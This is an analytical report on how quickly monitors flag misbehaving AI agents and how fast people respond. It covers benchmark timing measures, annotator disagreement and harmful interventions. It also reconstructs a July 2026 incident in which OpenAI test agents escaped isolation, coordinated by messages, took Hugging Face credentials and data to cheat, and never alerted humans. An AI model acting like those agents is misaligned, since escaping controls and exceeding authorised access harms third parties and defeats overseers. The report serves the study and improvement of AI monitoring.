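Call the divergence step *v* and the step at which the monitor first raises an alarm *a*. The benchmark's main measure, the Early Intervention Rate (EIR), is the share of alarms that come soon enough after the divergence:

EIR = (bad trajectories with *v* ≤ *a* ≤ *v* + *k*) / (bad trajectories with any alarm)

By default *k* is three steps. An alarm before the divergence step earns no credit. The second measure, the Intervention Gap (IG), is the average delay in steps:

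IG = average of (*a* − *v*) over bad trajectories with any alarm

The table applies both to six invented trajectories.

| Trajectory | Divergence step | Alarm | Gap | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 10 | +2 | Yes |
| C | 6 | 2 | −4 | No, premature |
| D | 4 | 11 | +7 | No, late |
| E | 9 | 4 | −5 | No, premature |
| F | 7 | None | | Not counted |

Two of the five alarms came within three steps of the divergence, so the EIR is 2/5, or 0.40. The IG is (0 + 2 − 4 + 7 − 5)/5 = 0. Only one alarm came at the right step, but the average gap is zero because the premature alarms cancelled out the late ones. Anyone using this measure should therefore also look at the individual gaps.

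The EIR has a different weakness because it leaves out the trajectories the monitor missed. A monitor that raised alarms only for A and B would score 2/2, or 1.0, although it caught nothing sooner than the first monitor did. Felicia and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the rate by recall, the share of bad trajectories with any alarm. That gives 1/3 for both monitors, the share of all bad trajectories that each caught in time.

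A third measure, Tokens Saved, estimates how much of the agent's output after the divergence would have been prevented by stopping the agent at the alarm. This comes closer to measuring prevented harm, but it counts text, and a one-line command can do more damage than a long program.

### Alarms that came before anything was wrong

For the main comparison, the researchers used 108 bad trajectories and 108 clean ones, all from incident patterns that had not been used to develop the monitors. One monitor checks each step against 847 fixed rules. The monitor that performed best uses a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge each step in the context of the previous five.

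| | Fixed rules | Random timing | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad trajectories with an alarm | 86% | | 95% |
| Early Intervention Rate | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Clean trajectories with an alarm | 78% | | 6% |

The rules caught most of the bad trajectories, but the timing of their alarms was no better than chance. More than three-quarters of those alarms came before the agent had departed from its task, and another 23% came in time, so almost none can have been late.

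Accuracy can hide bad timing because it is based on a single verdict for the whole trajectory. If an agent goes wrong at step 9 but the monitor flags harmless code at step 2, the trajectory still counts as correctly classified. A person who responds to the alarm at step 2 finds nothing wrong and lets the agent continue, and the monitor may give no new warning at step 9.

Accuracy does reveal the gap between the two monitors, although Felicia and colleagues write that the gap is completely invisible to it. The rules were right about 93 bad trajectories and 24 clean ones, an accuracy of 54%, compared with 95% for the language model. The rules' accuracy was low because they raised so many false alarms. Recall shows a much smaller difference, at 86% for the rules and 95% for the language model. The usual measures were more misleading on a larger set of 1,278 trajectories. The language model raised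 false alarms on 36% of the clean trajectories and the rules on only 19%, yet the language model's alarms were still much better timed.

Giving no credit for premature alarms is also debatable, because an early warning may be what a supervisor needs. *SafetyDrift* (2026) counts its monitor's warnings, which come an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, as successes. Most of them would count as failures under the Early Intervention Rate. One way to tell foresight from luck is to check how often the monitor also raises alarms on clean runs. The fixed rules fired on 86% of bad trajectories and 78% of clean ones, so an alarm carried almost no information. The monitor in *SafetyDrift* detected 95% of violations with a false alarm rate of 12%, so its early warnings are informative, although it was tested on different trajectories.

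False alarms matter even more when bad trajectories are rare. If one run in a thousand goes wrong, the language model would raise about 58 false alarms for each real one. How people handle so many alarms is a separate source of delay.

### Why the best score is hard to interpret

Felicia and colleagues also ran the language-model monitor with two other models on the same 216 trajectories.

| Model | Bad trajectories with an alarm (of 108) | Caught in time | EIR |
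|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 103 | 92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100 | 93 | 0.93 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 92 | 0.97 |

The count for o4-mini in the third column is calculated from its published percentages. All three models caught practically the same number of bad trajectories in time. o4-mini has clearly the best Early Intervention Rate because it raised fewer alarms outside the three-step window. It missed 13 bad trajectories altogether, compared with five for GPT-4.1-mini. It was better at avoiding false alarms, raising one on the clean trajectories while each of the others raised six.

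The short trajectories also make a high score easier to get. According to the published method, the generator picked a length between 3 and 20 steps at random and then a divergence step anywhere from the second to the second-last. Under those rules, about 44% of bad trajectories have three or fewer steps left after the divergence. The share is about 81% for trajectories of 3 to 8 steps and 20% for those of 15 to 20. When so few steps are left, the window reaches the end of the trajectory, so an alarm can come too early but not too late.

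This probably partly explains why, on the larger set, the language model's rate fell from 0.71 on the short trajectories to 0.47 on the long ones. The researchers take the drop as evidence that long trajectories are harder. They may be, but they also have more steps in which an alarm can come late. Real sessions are often far longer than 20 steps. The sessions in AgentLogs average 45.6 tool calls, and nobody has reported an Early Intervention Rate for trajectories of that length.

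The same monitor's overall Early Intervention Rate was 0.59 on the larger set and 0.89 on the smaller one. The researchers say that the larger set's clean trajectories resembled the material used to develop the rules. That may account for the difference in false alarms, but it doesn't explain the gap in the Early Intervention Rate, which depends only on bad trajectories. The language model beat the rules on both sets, and that ranking is better supported than either figure.

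### Three steps in seconds

The benchmark measures delay in steps, but people need a certain number of seconds to respond. Felicia and colleagues justify the three-step window as the usual cycle in which a person or an automatic switch can halt an agent after an alert, citing *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart's 2009 overview of methods for checking software while it runs. They also describe three steps as the median response delay in production monitoring systems, citing work from 2000 on detecting intrusions into computer networks. Both works appeared long before language-model agents, so neither can have measured how many steps such an agent takes while a person responds.

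Even if three steps were the right figure for a person's response, the formula would apply it to the wrong period. Its window covers the steps before the alarm, when the person has not yet begun to respond. The benchmark would count an alarm three steps after the divergence as early, but a supervisor who needs three steps to halt the agent would not stop it until six steps after the divergence.

Whether six steps is too late depends on the irreversible point, which the benchmark doesn't mark. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in one tool call. A monitor that raised the alarm as soon as that call finished would get full credit for timing, although stopping the agent then would not have prevented the deletion.

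The length of a step varies widely. In the coding logs from Zhu and colleagues, a typical step took about 5 seconds, but the mean was 28 because the 4% of tool calls that last over a minute account for 85% of all tool time. Three steps therefore take about 15 seconds at the typical speed and 85 at the mean. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), three open models took 6.0 to 7.2 steps a minute, or 25 to 30 seconds for three steps. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) timed a small, fast model fixing bugs and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions, so three steps would take less than five seconds.

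Suppose an action becomes irreversible six steps after the divergence, and a person takes a median of 15 seconds after the alarm to stop the agent, with the same spread as in the email example (a sigma of 0.6). The table shows the chance of stopping the agent in time.

| Seconds per step | Window | Alarm at the divergence step | Alarm three steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 s | 20% | 2% |
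| 5 | 30 s | 88% | 50% |
| 28 | 168 s | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Both alarms count equally towards the Early Intervention Rate. With a slow agent the difference between them hardly matters, but at five seconds a step the person is too late half the time with the later alarm and one time in eight with the earlier one. A stricter window would help distinguish them. On the larger set, 59% of the language model's alarms came within three steps of the divergence but only 34% within one step.

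The monitor also needs time to compute its verdict. The language model took less than a second per step in all the set-ups tested. This delay is negligible when an agent takes 28 seconds per step, but if it is close to a full second, it lasts more than half a step for the fastest agents.

An agent's speed can determine whether a monitor works at all. Modgil replayed 20 coding trajectories through a monitor that keeps a running score of signs of trouble, such as errors, and sounds an alarm whenever the score is above a threshold. The score decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. With one second between actions, the score crossed the threshold in every trajectory and stayed above it, producing a median of 18 alarms per trajectory. With 60 seconds between actions, the score decayed faster than it grew, and 19 of the 20 trajectories produced no alarm. A simpler monitor that counted errors per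 action, ignoring time, raised the same alarms at every speed. An alarm delay measured on a fast agent may therefore not predict the delay on a slow one, even when both agents take the same steps.

### Agreeing on a violation but not on when to step in

Any measured delay depends on when timing starts. The benchmark's reviewers agreed well on the divergence step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

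In Modgil's earlier study, *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators read the same 56-action trajectory, in which an agent struggled with a bug in an astronomy program and eventually fixed it. Using identical written instructions, they marked each action at which someone should have told the agent to halt, consider alternatives or say what was unclear. The instructions said that intervening should be the exception.

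The annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. They marked 23 different actions between them, of which six had marks from two people and none from all three. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement for more than two people, compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Three annotators make three pairs per action, or 168 pairs in all. On each of the 23 marked actions, two of the three pairs disagreed:

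observed disagreement = (23 × 2) / 168 ≈ 0.274

If the same number of marks had been scattered at random, the expected disagreement would have been 0.287. Alpha is then

1 − 0.274 / 0.287 ≈ 0.047

which is barely better than chance. A common minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. The best pair of annotators reached a kappa of 0.35, and the worst pair agreed less often than chance would predict.

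This is one trajectory with three annotators, so it can't show how much people disagree in general. The calculation is also strict, since two people who mark neighbouring actions count as disagreeing, and the benchmark's three-step window would have allowed that difference. But the task was hard enough that one annotator at first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification. Modgil discarded those answers and had the annotator start again with clearer instructions.

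The two results are compatible because the reviewers and the annotators had different tasks. A reviewer finds a divergence step by comparing what the agent did with what it was authorised to do. The benchmark also had a definite answer, since the generator had been told where to put the violation. The annotation guidelines, given in an earlier version of the paper, made the task easier still by having annotators treat ambiguous steps as harmless and mark the first clear violation.

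To choose when to step in, an annotator has to predict whether the agent will recover unaided and whether an interruption would help, then decide how much wasted work to tolerate. Annotators can reasonably disagree on each of these even when they agree on everything the agent has done so far. In the astronomy example, the agent finished the job, so it is not clear that anybody needed to step in.

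The choice of starting point can make a measured window several times longer or shorter. Two of the annotators marked the first action, numbered 0, and two others marked action 33. If the agent had done something irreversible at action 50, which it did not, the window would be 50 actions counting from action 0 and 17 counting from action 33. At five seconds per action, those windows would last 250 and 85 seconds. At 28 seconds per action, they would last about 23 and 8 minutes.

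The divergence step is the better starting point for measuring a window because other people can check it. But it will be harder to find in real logs than in generated ones, and it leaves out any warning signs from before the agent broke a rule. Modgil suggests treating the moment to intervene as a distribution over many annotators instead of a single correct answer. An investigator could then report when a quarter, half and three-quarters of the annotators would have stepped in, and calculate the margin for each.

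In the follow-up, Modgil tested monitors that respond to a change in the running score rather than its level. One of them cut the constant alarms to at most three per trajectory. But on the trajectory with human labels, seven of the nine alarms from these monitors still didn't match any action that at least two annotators had marked. The two that did match came from a version that fired so often that Modgil attributed the matches to luck.

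### When stepping in makes things worse

If people can't agree on the right moment to step in, one option is to do so at the first sign of trouble. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that does this. Its monitor, a small language model, predicted whether an agent was going to fail at its task, and scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the monitor predicted a likely failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and made it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

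On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, no agent did better with these interventions. One agent, running MiniMax-M2.1, dropped from 64% correct to 38%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the first or second step of runs in which the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After a single undo, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions, up to the limit of three per run. Agents frequently failed to recover after that, even with plenty of steps left.

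The change in the success rate depends on three quantities:

change = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, *r* is the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervention helps only if

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued 12% of the failures (*r*) and ruined 56% of the successes (*d*), so it helps only above a threshold failure rate of 0.56/0.68, or 82%. For this agent, the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 percentage points in the success rate. The best gain in the pilot was 4.7 points, and the clearest gain in the full test of 202 tasks was 2.8. If *r* and *d* stayed the same for an agent that failed only 40% of the time, intervention would lower its success rate by 29 points.

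Even a perfect monitor that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have gained only 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA. Waiting to intervene reduced the harm. One of the other agents answered 57% correctly without intervention, 51% with the monitor, and 53% with a simple rule of intervening only after the fifth step.

These experiments measured wrong answers and failed tasks, not damage, and that changes the threshold. If a failure costs *H* and a ruined success costs *C*, intervention is worthwhile when

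*p* > *dC* / (*rH* + *dC*)

With the pilot's values for *r* and *d*, the threshold falls from 82% to about 4% if a failure is 100 times as bad as a ruined success. Stepping in early can therefore be right for an action that might delete a live database and wrong for one that might give a poor answer. A false alarm should also do less harm if a person only pauses the agent, looks at the next action and lets it continue unchanged. Vasudev and colleagues didn't test this, because every intervention in their study either undid the agent's work or told it that it was probably failing.

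## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills left the environment meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. People at OpenAI had received several warnings that summer, days or weeks before the harm. Tests of monitors measure how late an alarm is, but in this case most of the delay came after the warnings.

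OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives many of the times to the minute. Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a detailed timeline on 27 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

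| Time (UTC) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Use the internet without permission and leave messages for one another | An OpenAI team observes some of this |
| Sat 27 June | Scan OpenAI's research network | A security tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| Late Sat 4 July | Overload an internal OpenAI service, which fails | |
| Sun 5 July, 19:50 | | OpenAI has opened a security incident |
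| Tue 7 July | | OpenAI resumes testing |
| Wed 8 July, 00:06 | Reach the internet again | |
| Thu 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered | |
| Sat 11 July, 04:38 | Obtain confidential data from Hugging Face | |
| Sat 11 July, 16:07 | Run their first command on a Hugging Face server | |
| Mon 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action | Hugging Face has cut off their access |
| Thu 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
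| Sun 19 July, 12:03 | | A security tool alerts OpenAI |
| Sun 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| Mon 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 23 to 29 July | | OpenAI shuts down the remaining versions of the main model |

### Warnings before the breach

The team that noticed the activity in late May did not handle security incidents. On 27 June, the on-call staff also learned that agents were leaving messages for one another. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message exchange and its significance on 5 July. An organisation's time to notice includes the time it takes for one employee's observation to reach another, which in this case was more than 40 days.

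On 27 June, staff investigated the alert, correctly traced it to the hacking test, and advised that the test could continue. The breach was still two weeks away, so the failure belongs under *P*c in the nuclear formula, the term for a wrong decision made despite having enough time. One likely reason is that the test was supposed to make models hack, so signs of hacking could look like the test working as intended.

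OpenAI acted quickly on 5 July. It took the failed service offline and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours after it says it opened the incident. It fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 that evening, and agents were back on the internet about three hours later. A measurement that ended when the agents stopped would count 5 July as a success, even though OpenAI restarted the test before the right people understood the problem.

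OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a post on the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote "should have" instead of "could have".

None of the warnings came from the agents. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in the records they searched where an agent considered whether to tell a human about the hacking or cheating, and no agent tried to.

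### Why Hugging Face's alert paged nobody

Hugging Face's security software, which uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise, detected the intrusion from a combination of signals, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the software did not raise the alert's priority, so it didn't page the on-call team. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, written for the security firm SecureLayer7, describes this as a failure of escalation rather than detection.

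noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the July timeline, gives a slightly different explanation, in which nobody put the signals together while the attack was under way. Hugging Face's own statement fits Hatagale's version better. Both accounts agree that the alert's priority stayed too low.

The breach began at 04:38 on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on the Monday. Neither its disclosure nor the two summaries give the time of the first alert, so the delay can't be divided exactly into the wait for someone to read the alert and the response that followed. The weekend could account for most of it. Suppose that the software raised a low-priority alert when the breach began and that somebody first read it at 07:00 on Monday. The alert would have waited for just over 50 hours, and the response would have taken the remaining 7 hours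 and 14 minutes.

If the software had instead paged someone within 10 minutes, and the response had taken just as long, Hugging Face would have cut the agents off at about noon on Saturday, four hours before they ran their first command on its servers. If that command had triggered the first alert, Hugging Face would have cut them off at about 23:30 that night. By then, based on the time noze reports, the agents had held administrator access to several groups of servers for about 48 minutes.

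Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This should remove the weekend delay for alerts that the software rates as severe. The change doesn't help when a serious alert gets a low rating, as happened in July, although Hugging Face says it has also improved detection. Weekend cover matters at OpenAI too, since its alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday.

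### Ten answers to "how long did they have?"

The measured time for the same events varies widely depending on where the count starts and ends. In the table, "breach" means the first confirmed release of confidential data, at 04:38 on 11 July.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff observe unauthorised activity | Breach | About 45 days |
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Breach | About 2 weeks |
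| OpenAI's security incident of 5 July | Breach | 5 days 9 hours |
| Agents regain internet access | Breach | 3 days 5 hours |
| An agent prepares the breach (03:12) | Breach | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| An agent starts the final step (04:35) | Breach | 3 minutes |
| First recovered action | Cut-off | 4 days 12 hours |
| Breach | Cut-off | 2 days 10 hours |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July | First runs stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes |
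| OpenAI's alert of 19 July | Last known version of the model shut down | About 10 days |

The longest time before the breach, 45 days, is more than 20,000 times the shortest. The intervention window for the breach was between three minutes and an hour and a half, or a little longer if the agent decided on the breach before it began preparing. This range is the relevant figure for a person or program watching that agent. The 45 days show that OpenAI as an organisation clearly had time to prevent the breach.

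The time from the first recovered action to the cut-off is a poor measure of Hugging Face's response, because almost half of it passed before the agents obtained anything from Hugging Face. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian-links, quotes the company's own figure of roughly two and a half days for the time the agents were inside its systems.

The time available to respond also depends on which event is chosen as the end point. At 05:04, 26 minutes after the breach, the agents shared Hugging Face's login credentials with one another. Hugging Face could limit that damage later by revoking the credentials, but it couldn't delete the agents' copies of private data. The first command on its servers came eleven hours later. A response that took six hours would have been too late to stop the first leak but early enough to prevent most of what followed.

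The first stops came 5 hours and 34 minutes after OpenAI's alert. OpenAI reports that separate activity inside its own systems triggered the alert. It came more than eight days after the Hugging Face breach began and almost six days after the last recovered action. The interval is therefore not the response time to that breach, and even an immediate response to the alert could not have protected Hugging Face.

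### Connecting the two investigations

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The companies made the connection three days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts a conference talk in which OpenAI said it had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its own investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. If the companies had compared their evidence on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped the test two days earlier.

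OpenAI began stopping active runs at 17:37 on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. At 00:55 on 20 July, responders deleted an administrator account that an agent had created eight hours earlier. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, but OpenAI says it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which staff had identified after the earlier report.

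When thousands of agents are running on several versions of a model, the stop latency lasts until someone has checked that none is still running. OpenAI says it is building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or test, which should shorten the stop latency.

### One action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The period from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July lasted 387,960 seconds, so the average is

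387,960 / 17,600 ≈ 22 seconds per action

or about 163 actions an hour. The daily counts in noze's summary of the company's report add up to 17,613, which agrees with the rounded total.

| Day | Actions | Actions per hour | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 175 | 21 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | 76 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | 11 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | 22 |
| 13 July (to 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 | 45 |

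The agents were almost seven times as active on 11 July as on the day before. An average over the whole period doesn't show the quiet day, when a person would have had the most time to investigate each action. At 18 seconds per action, the mean response time in the email example, a person would have needed 96 minutes to review an average hour's actions from 11 July.

These rates combine the activity of many agents, so 22 seconds is not the time available to stop any one of them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The rates are also too low, because Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs that the agents left on one outside computer and could count only those it recovered. In the five days from the evening of 8 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 580 an hour.

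The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. Hatagale reports that only 56 of the recovered actions, or 0.3%, moved data out. On average, one such action occurred about every two hours, among more than 300 others.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents that were sending messages, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably ended their runs. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone did this in response to the attack, and Hugging Face did not cut off the remaining agents until more than 36 hours later. This apparently accidental stop may partly explain why the rate halved on 12 July, so the fall is not evidence that people were getting the attack under control.

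### OpenAI's 30-minute targets

OpenAI has since set two time limits for the monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions:

1. Once a monitor has flagged worrying activity, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

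Together, the targets allow up to an hour between the flag and the decision to pause. In that hour, the agents would have taken about 163 recorded actions at their average rate, or about 320 at their average rate for 11 July. The busiest hour probably had more. If half of that day's actions fell within six hours, the agents averaged about 640 an hour during that period.

The hour does not cover the whole response. Like the EU's five-second rule for trading alerts, the first target leaves out part of the delay, in this case the time between the activity and the flag. Neither target limits the stop latency. The full time needed is

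*T* = time until the monitor flags the activity + up to 30 minutes + up to 30 minutes + *L*

This table uses the events of 11 July to show what a one-hour response could have achieved if the monitor had flagged the activity immediately, staff had used the full hour, and the agents had then stopped at once.

| Activity flagged | Agents stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, 03:12 | 04:12 | 26 minutes before the breach |
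| Final step, 04:35 | 05:35 | 57 minutes after the breach, but over 10 hours before the first command |

The targets are therefore short enough to limit an attack that lasts a day, but too long to prevent a leak that takes three minutes. To prevent actions that fast, either the monitor has to detect the preparation or the software has to stop the agent without waiting for a person.

The targets would also have made a difference inside OpenAI on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, so a one-hour target would have run out at 13:03, before the agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets at 14:43 and gained full control of one of its servers at 15:59. OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37, three minutes after an agent had solved the task it was originally given.

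The second target's most useful feature may be that it makes pausing the default. On 27 June, staff confirmed that the suspicious activity was real and let the test continue. The new rule would require them to pause unless they could show that the alert was false. However, the rule covers only alerts in the most severe category, and the 27 June alert came from a different kind of security tool. Whether staff must pause therefore depends on how the system rates an alert, which is the step that failed at Hugging Face.

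People can also miss a page. OpenAI is working on software to end a test if staff don't respond within a short time, and says its eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic shutdown would remove both half-hours from the calculation, but it would also end some harmless tests.

### Would the new monitors have caught it earlier?

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they did not run on this test. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have flagged the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

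To meet that description, the page would have had to come before 04:38 on 10 July. That timing is plausible, because a monitor would have had plenty to find by then. The agents had been using the internet without permission for more than two days. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on their main channel, which was about 50 hours before the breach. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was outside the task, and they rarely showed interest in hiding it from people.

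OpenAI doesn't specify which activity it counts as the first or which event it counts as the breach. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July, 19 hours before the first leak and 30 hours before the first command on a server. An alert at that moment would support or contradict the claim depending on which of those two later events counts as the breach.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI tested its monitors with hindsight. During its investigation, it improved their ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident, then found that they were very effective at flagging activity from the same incident. This is a useful check that the improvements work, but a weak test of how the monitors would handle unfamiliar behaviour. It also doesn't show what OpenAI's monitors would have caught in early July, before anyone knew what to look for. It isn't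 clear how much the improved version used in the investigation differs from the one now in service.

OpenAI has also not published how many false alarms the monitors would have raised. This matters because a monitor that flagged every run would also have paged staff in time. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If 20,000 runs were harmless and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have 200 false alarms to check. At 30 minutes each, that would take 100 hours, and an overloaded team might dismiss the real alarm. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the claim, because OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside the scope of their investigation.

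Even a timely page would not have guaranteed that the agents stopped. The chance of preventing the breach is

P(alert in time) × P(staff pause the test) × P(the pause lasts until the problem is fixed)

With invented values of 90%, 70% and 70% for the three factors, their product is only about 44%. OpenAI's claim is about the first factor. The decision on 27 June shows that the second can fail, and the restart on 7 July shows that the third can too.

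A fairer test would use a version of the monitors from before the incident. OpenAI could run that version on the July records in their original order, mixed with records from ordinary tests, and publish the time of the first alert and the number of false alerts. OpenAI could then give the alerts to staff who don't know how the incident ended and record whether they pause the test, how long they take, and what they would require before restarting it.

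## How long human review of alarms takes

OpenAI's 30-minute targets apply to future alerts, and outsiders have little evidence of how long staff at any AI company usually take to deal with one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report this time. The paper is from Apollo Research, which studies AI risks and tests companies' monitors. In the paper, "handoff" means the gradual transfer of AI research from staff to AI agents, including the work of checking other agents.

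### From the agent's action to the fix

The proposed measure, time-to-review-and-patch, is the sum of three delays:

1. from the agent's activity to the monitor's flag
2. from the flag to a person's review
3. from the review to mitigation

The measured time therefore runs from the agent's action until staff have dealt with the problem. Elsewhere the paper describes the measure as the time staff take after a monitor correctly flags an issue, which would be a later starting point. The time measured from the agent's action is the one to compare with an intervention window.

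Pistillo and colleagues illustrate the three delays with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run 2.5 hours after that. If these intervals ran one after another, they total at most 2 hours 48 minutes, and about 90% of that time came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. An agent takes more than 300 steps in 2.5 hours at 28 seconds a step, the mean in the coding logs from Zhu and colleagues.

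The end of the measured period is harder to define. Staff might end a run within minutes, revoke the agent's credentials the same day, and take weeks to change how they train the next model. All of these are mitigation, and the paper doesn't specify which one ends the period. Companies could avoid the ambiguity by reporting both the time until the agent stopped and the time until staff had repaired the damage.

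Pistillo and colleagues call the whole period "a window of temporary, unintentional Handoff", because the agent can keep working and take further harmful actions until people intervene. If the run has already finished, that agent can't do anything more, but its changes stay in place during a slow review and other agents can build on them.

The paper recommends that companies give the figure to the government, publish it in the safety reports that some laws require, or do both, and that independent assessors check it. If flags pile up and the time suddenly lengthens, this would warn the government that reviewers can't keep up. Companies would separately report any flags that AI agents resolved without a person, and how long those took.

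Speed alone is a poor target because a reviewer could score well by dismissing every alarm in ten seconds. The paper therefore pairs the measure with a test in which the company plants flaws in agents' work and counts how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

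### What companies have published

No company appears to publish the total time regularly. In asynchronous monitoring, the total consists of five successive delays, and companies have released numbers for only some of them. Pistillo and colleagues collected the times below from company reports.

| Delay | Ends when | Published times |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The monitor can read the record | None |
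| Automatic review | The monitor raises an alarm | OpenAI: within 30 minutes of the end of a conversation; within 15 minutes of the behaviour in one incident |
| Waiting | A person opens the alarm | OpenAI: 3 minutes in the same incident. Anthropic: almost always within a week of the transcript |
| Review | The person reaches a verdict | None separately |
| Stop | The agent halts | OpenAI: 2.5 hours for review and stop together, in the same incident |

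A monitor that waits for a conversation to end adds the rest of that conversation to the delay. If an agent does something harmful in the first minute of a three-hour session and the review finishes 30 minutes after the session ends, almost three and a half hours have passed since the action.

Logging usually takes little time, but no later step in the review can happen without it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a logging failure involving human users. From May 2025 until April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off both blocking and logging on platforms where contractors tested Anthropic's models, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer.

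Anthropic gives the "within a week" figure in its August 2026 risk report, and adds that reviews happen within a few days when a model is newly deployed. That figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's three minutes, because it is a limit that covers nearly all of Anthropic's reviews, while OpenAI's figure comes from a single incident that it chose to disclose.

Anthropic's figure also covers only the alarms that somebody reviews. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. An average would have the same problem. If staff receive 100 alarms in a week, resolve 60 in an hour each, and never open the other 40, the average time for resolved alarms is one hour. It would still be one hour if 4,000 alarms went unopened. A useful report would give the share of all alarms resolved within fixed times, such as 30 minutes and a day, and the age of the oldest alarm still waiting.

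### One reviewer and a queue

The wait for a person depends on how busy that person is, and it grows much faster than the number of alarms. Suppose that alarms arrive at random and that one reviewer, always on duty, deals with them in order. A review takes 10 minutes on average, but the times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If *μ* is the number of alarms the reviewer can handle in an hour, here six, and *λ* is the number that arrive, then

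average time from alarm to verdict = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours

and the chance of a verdict within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*)

| Alarms per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a verdict | Verdict within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 63% |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 39% |
| 5.8 | 97% | 5 hours | 10% |

At six alarms an hour or more, the queue keeps growing.

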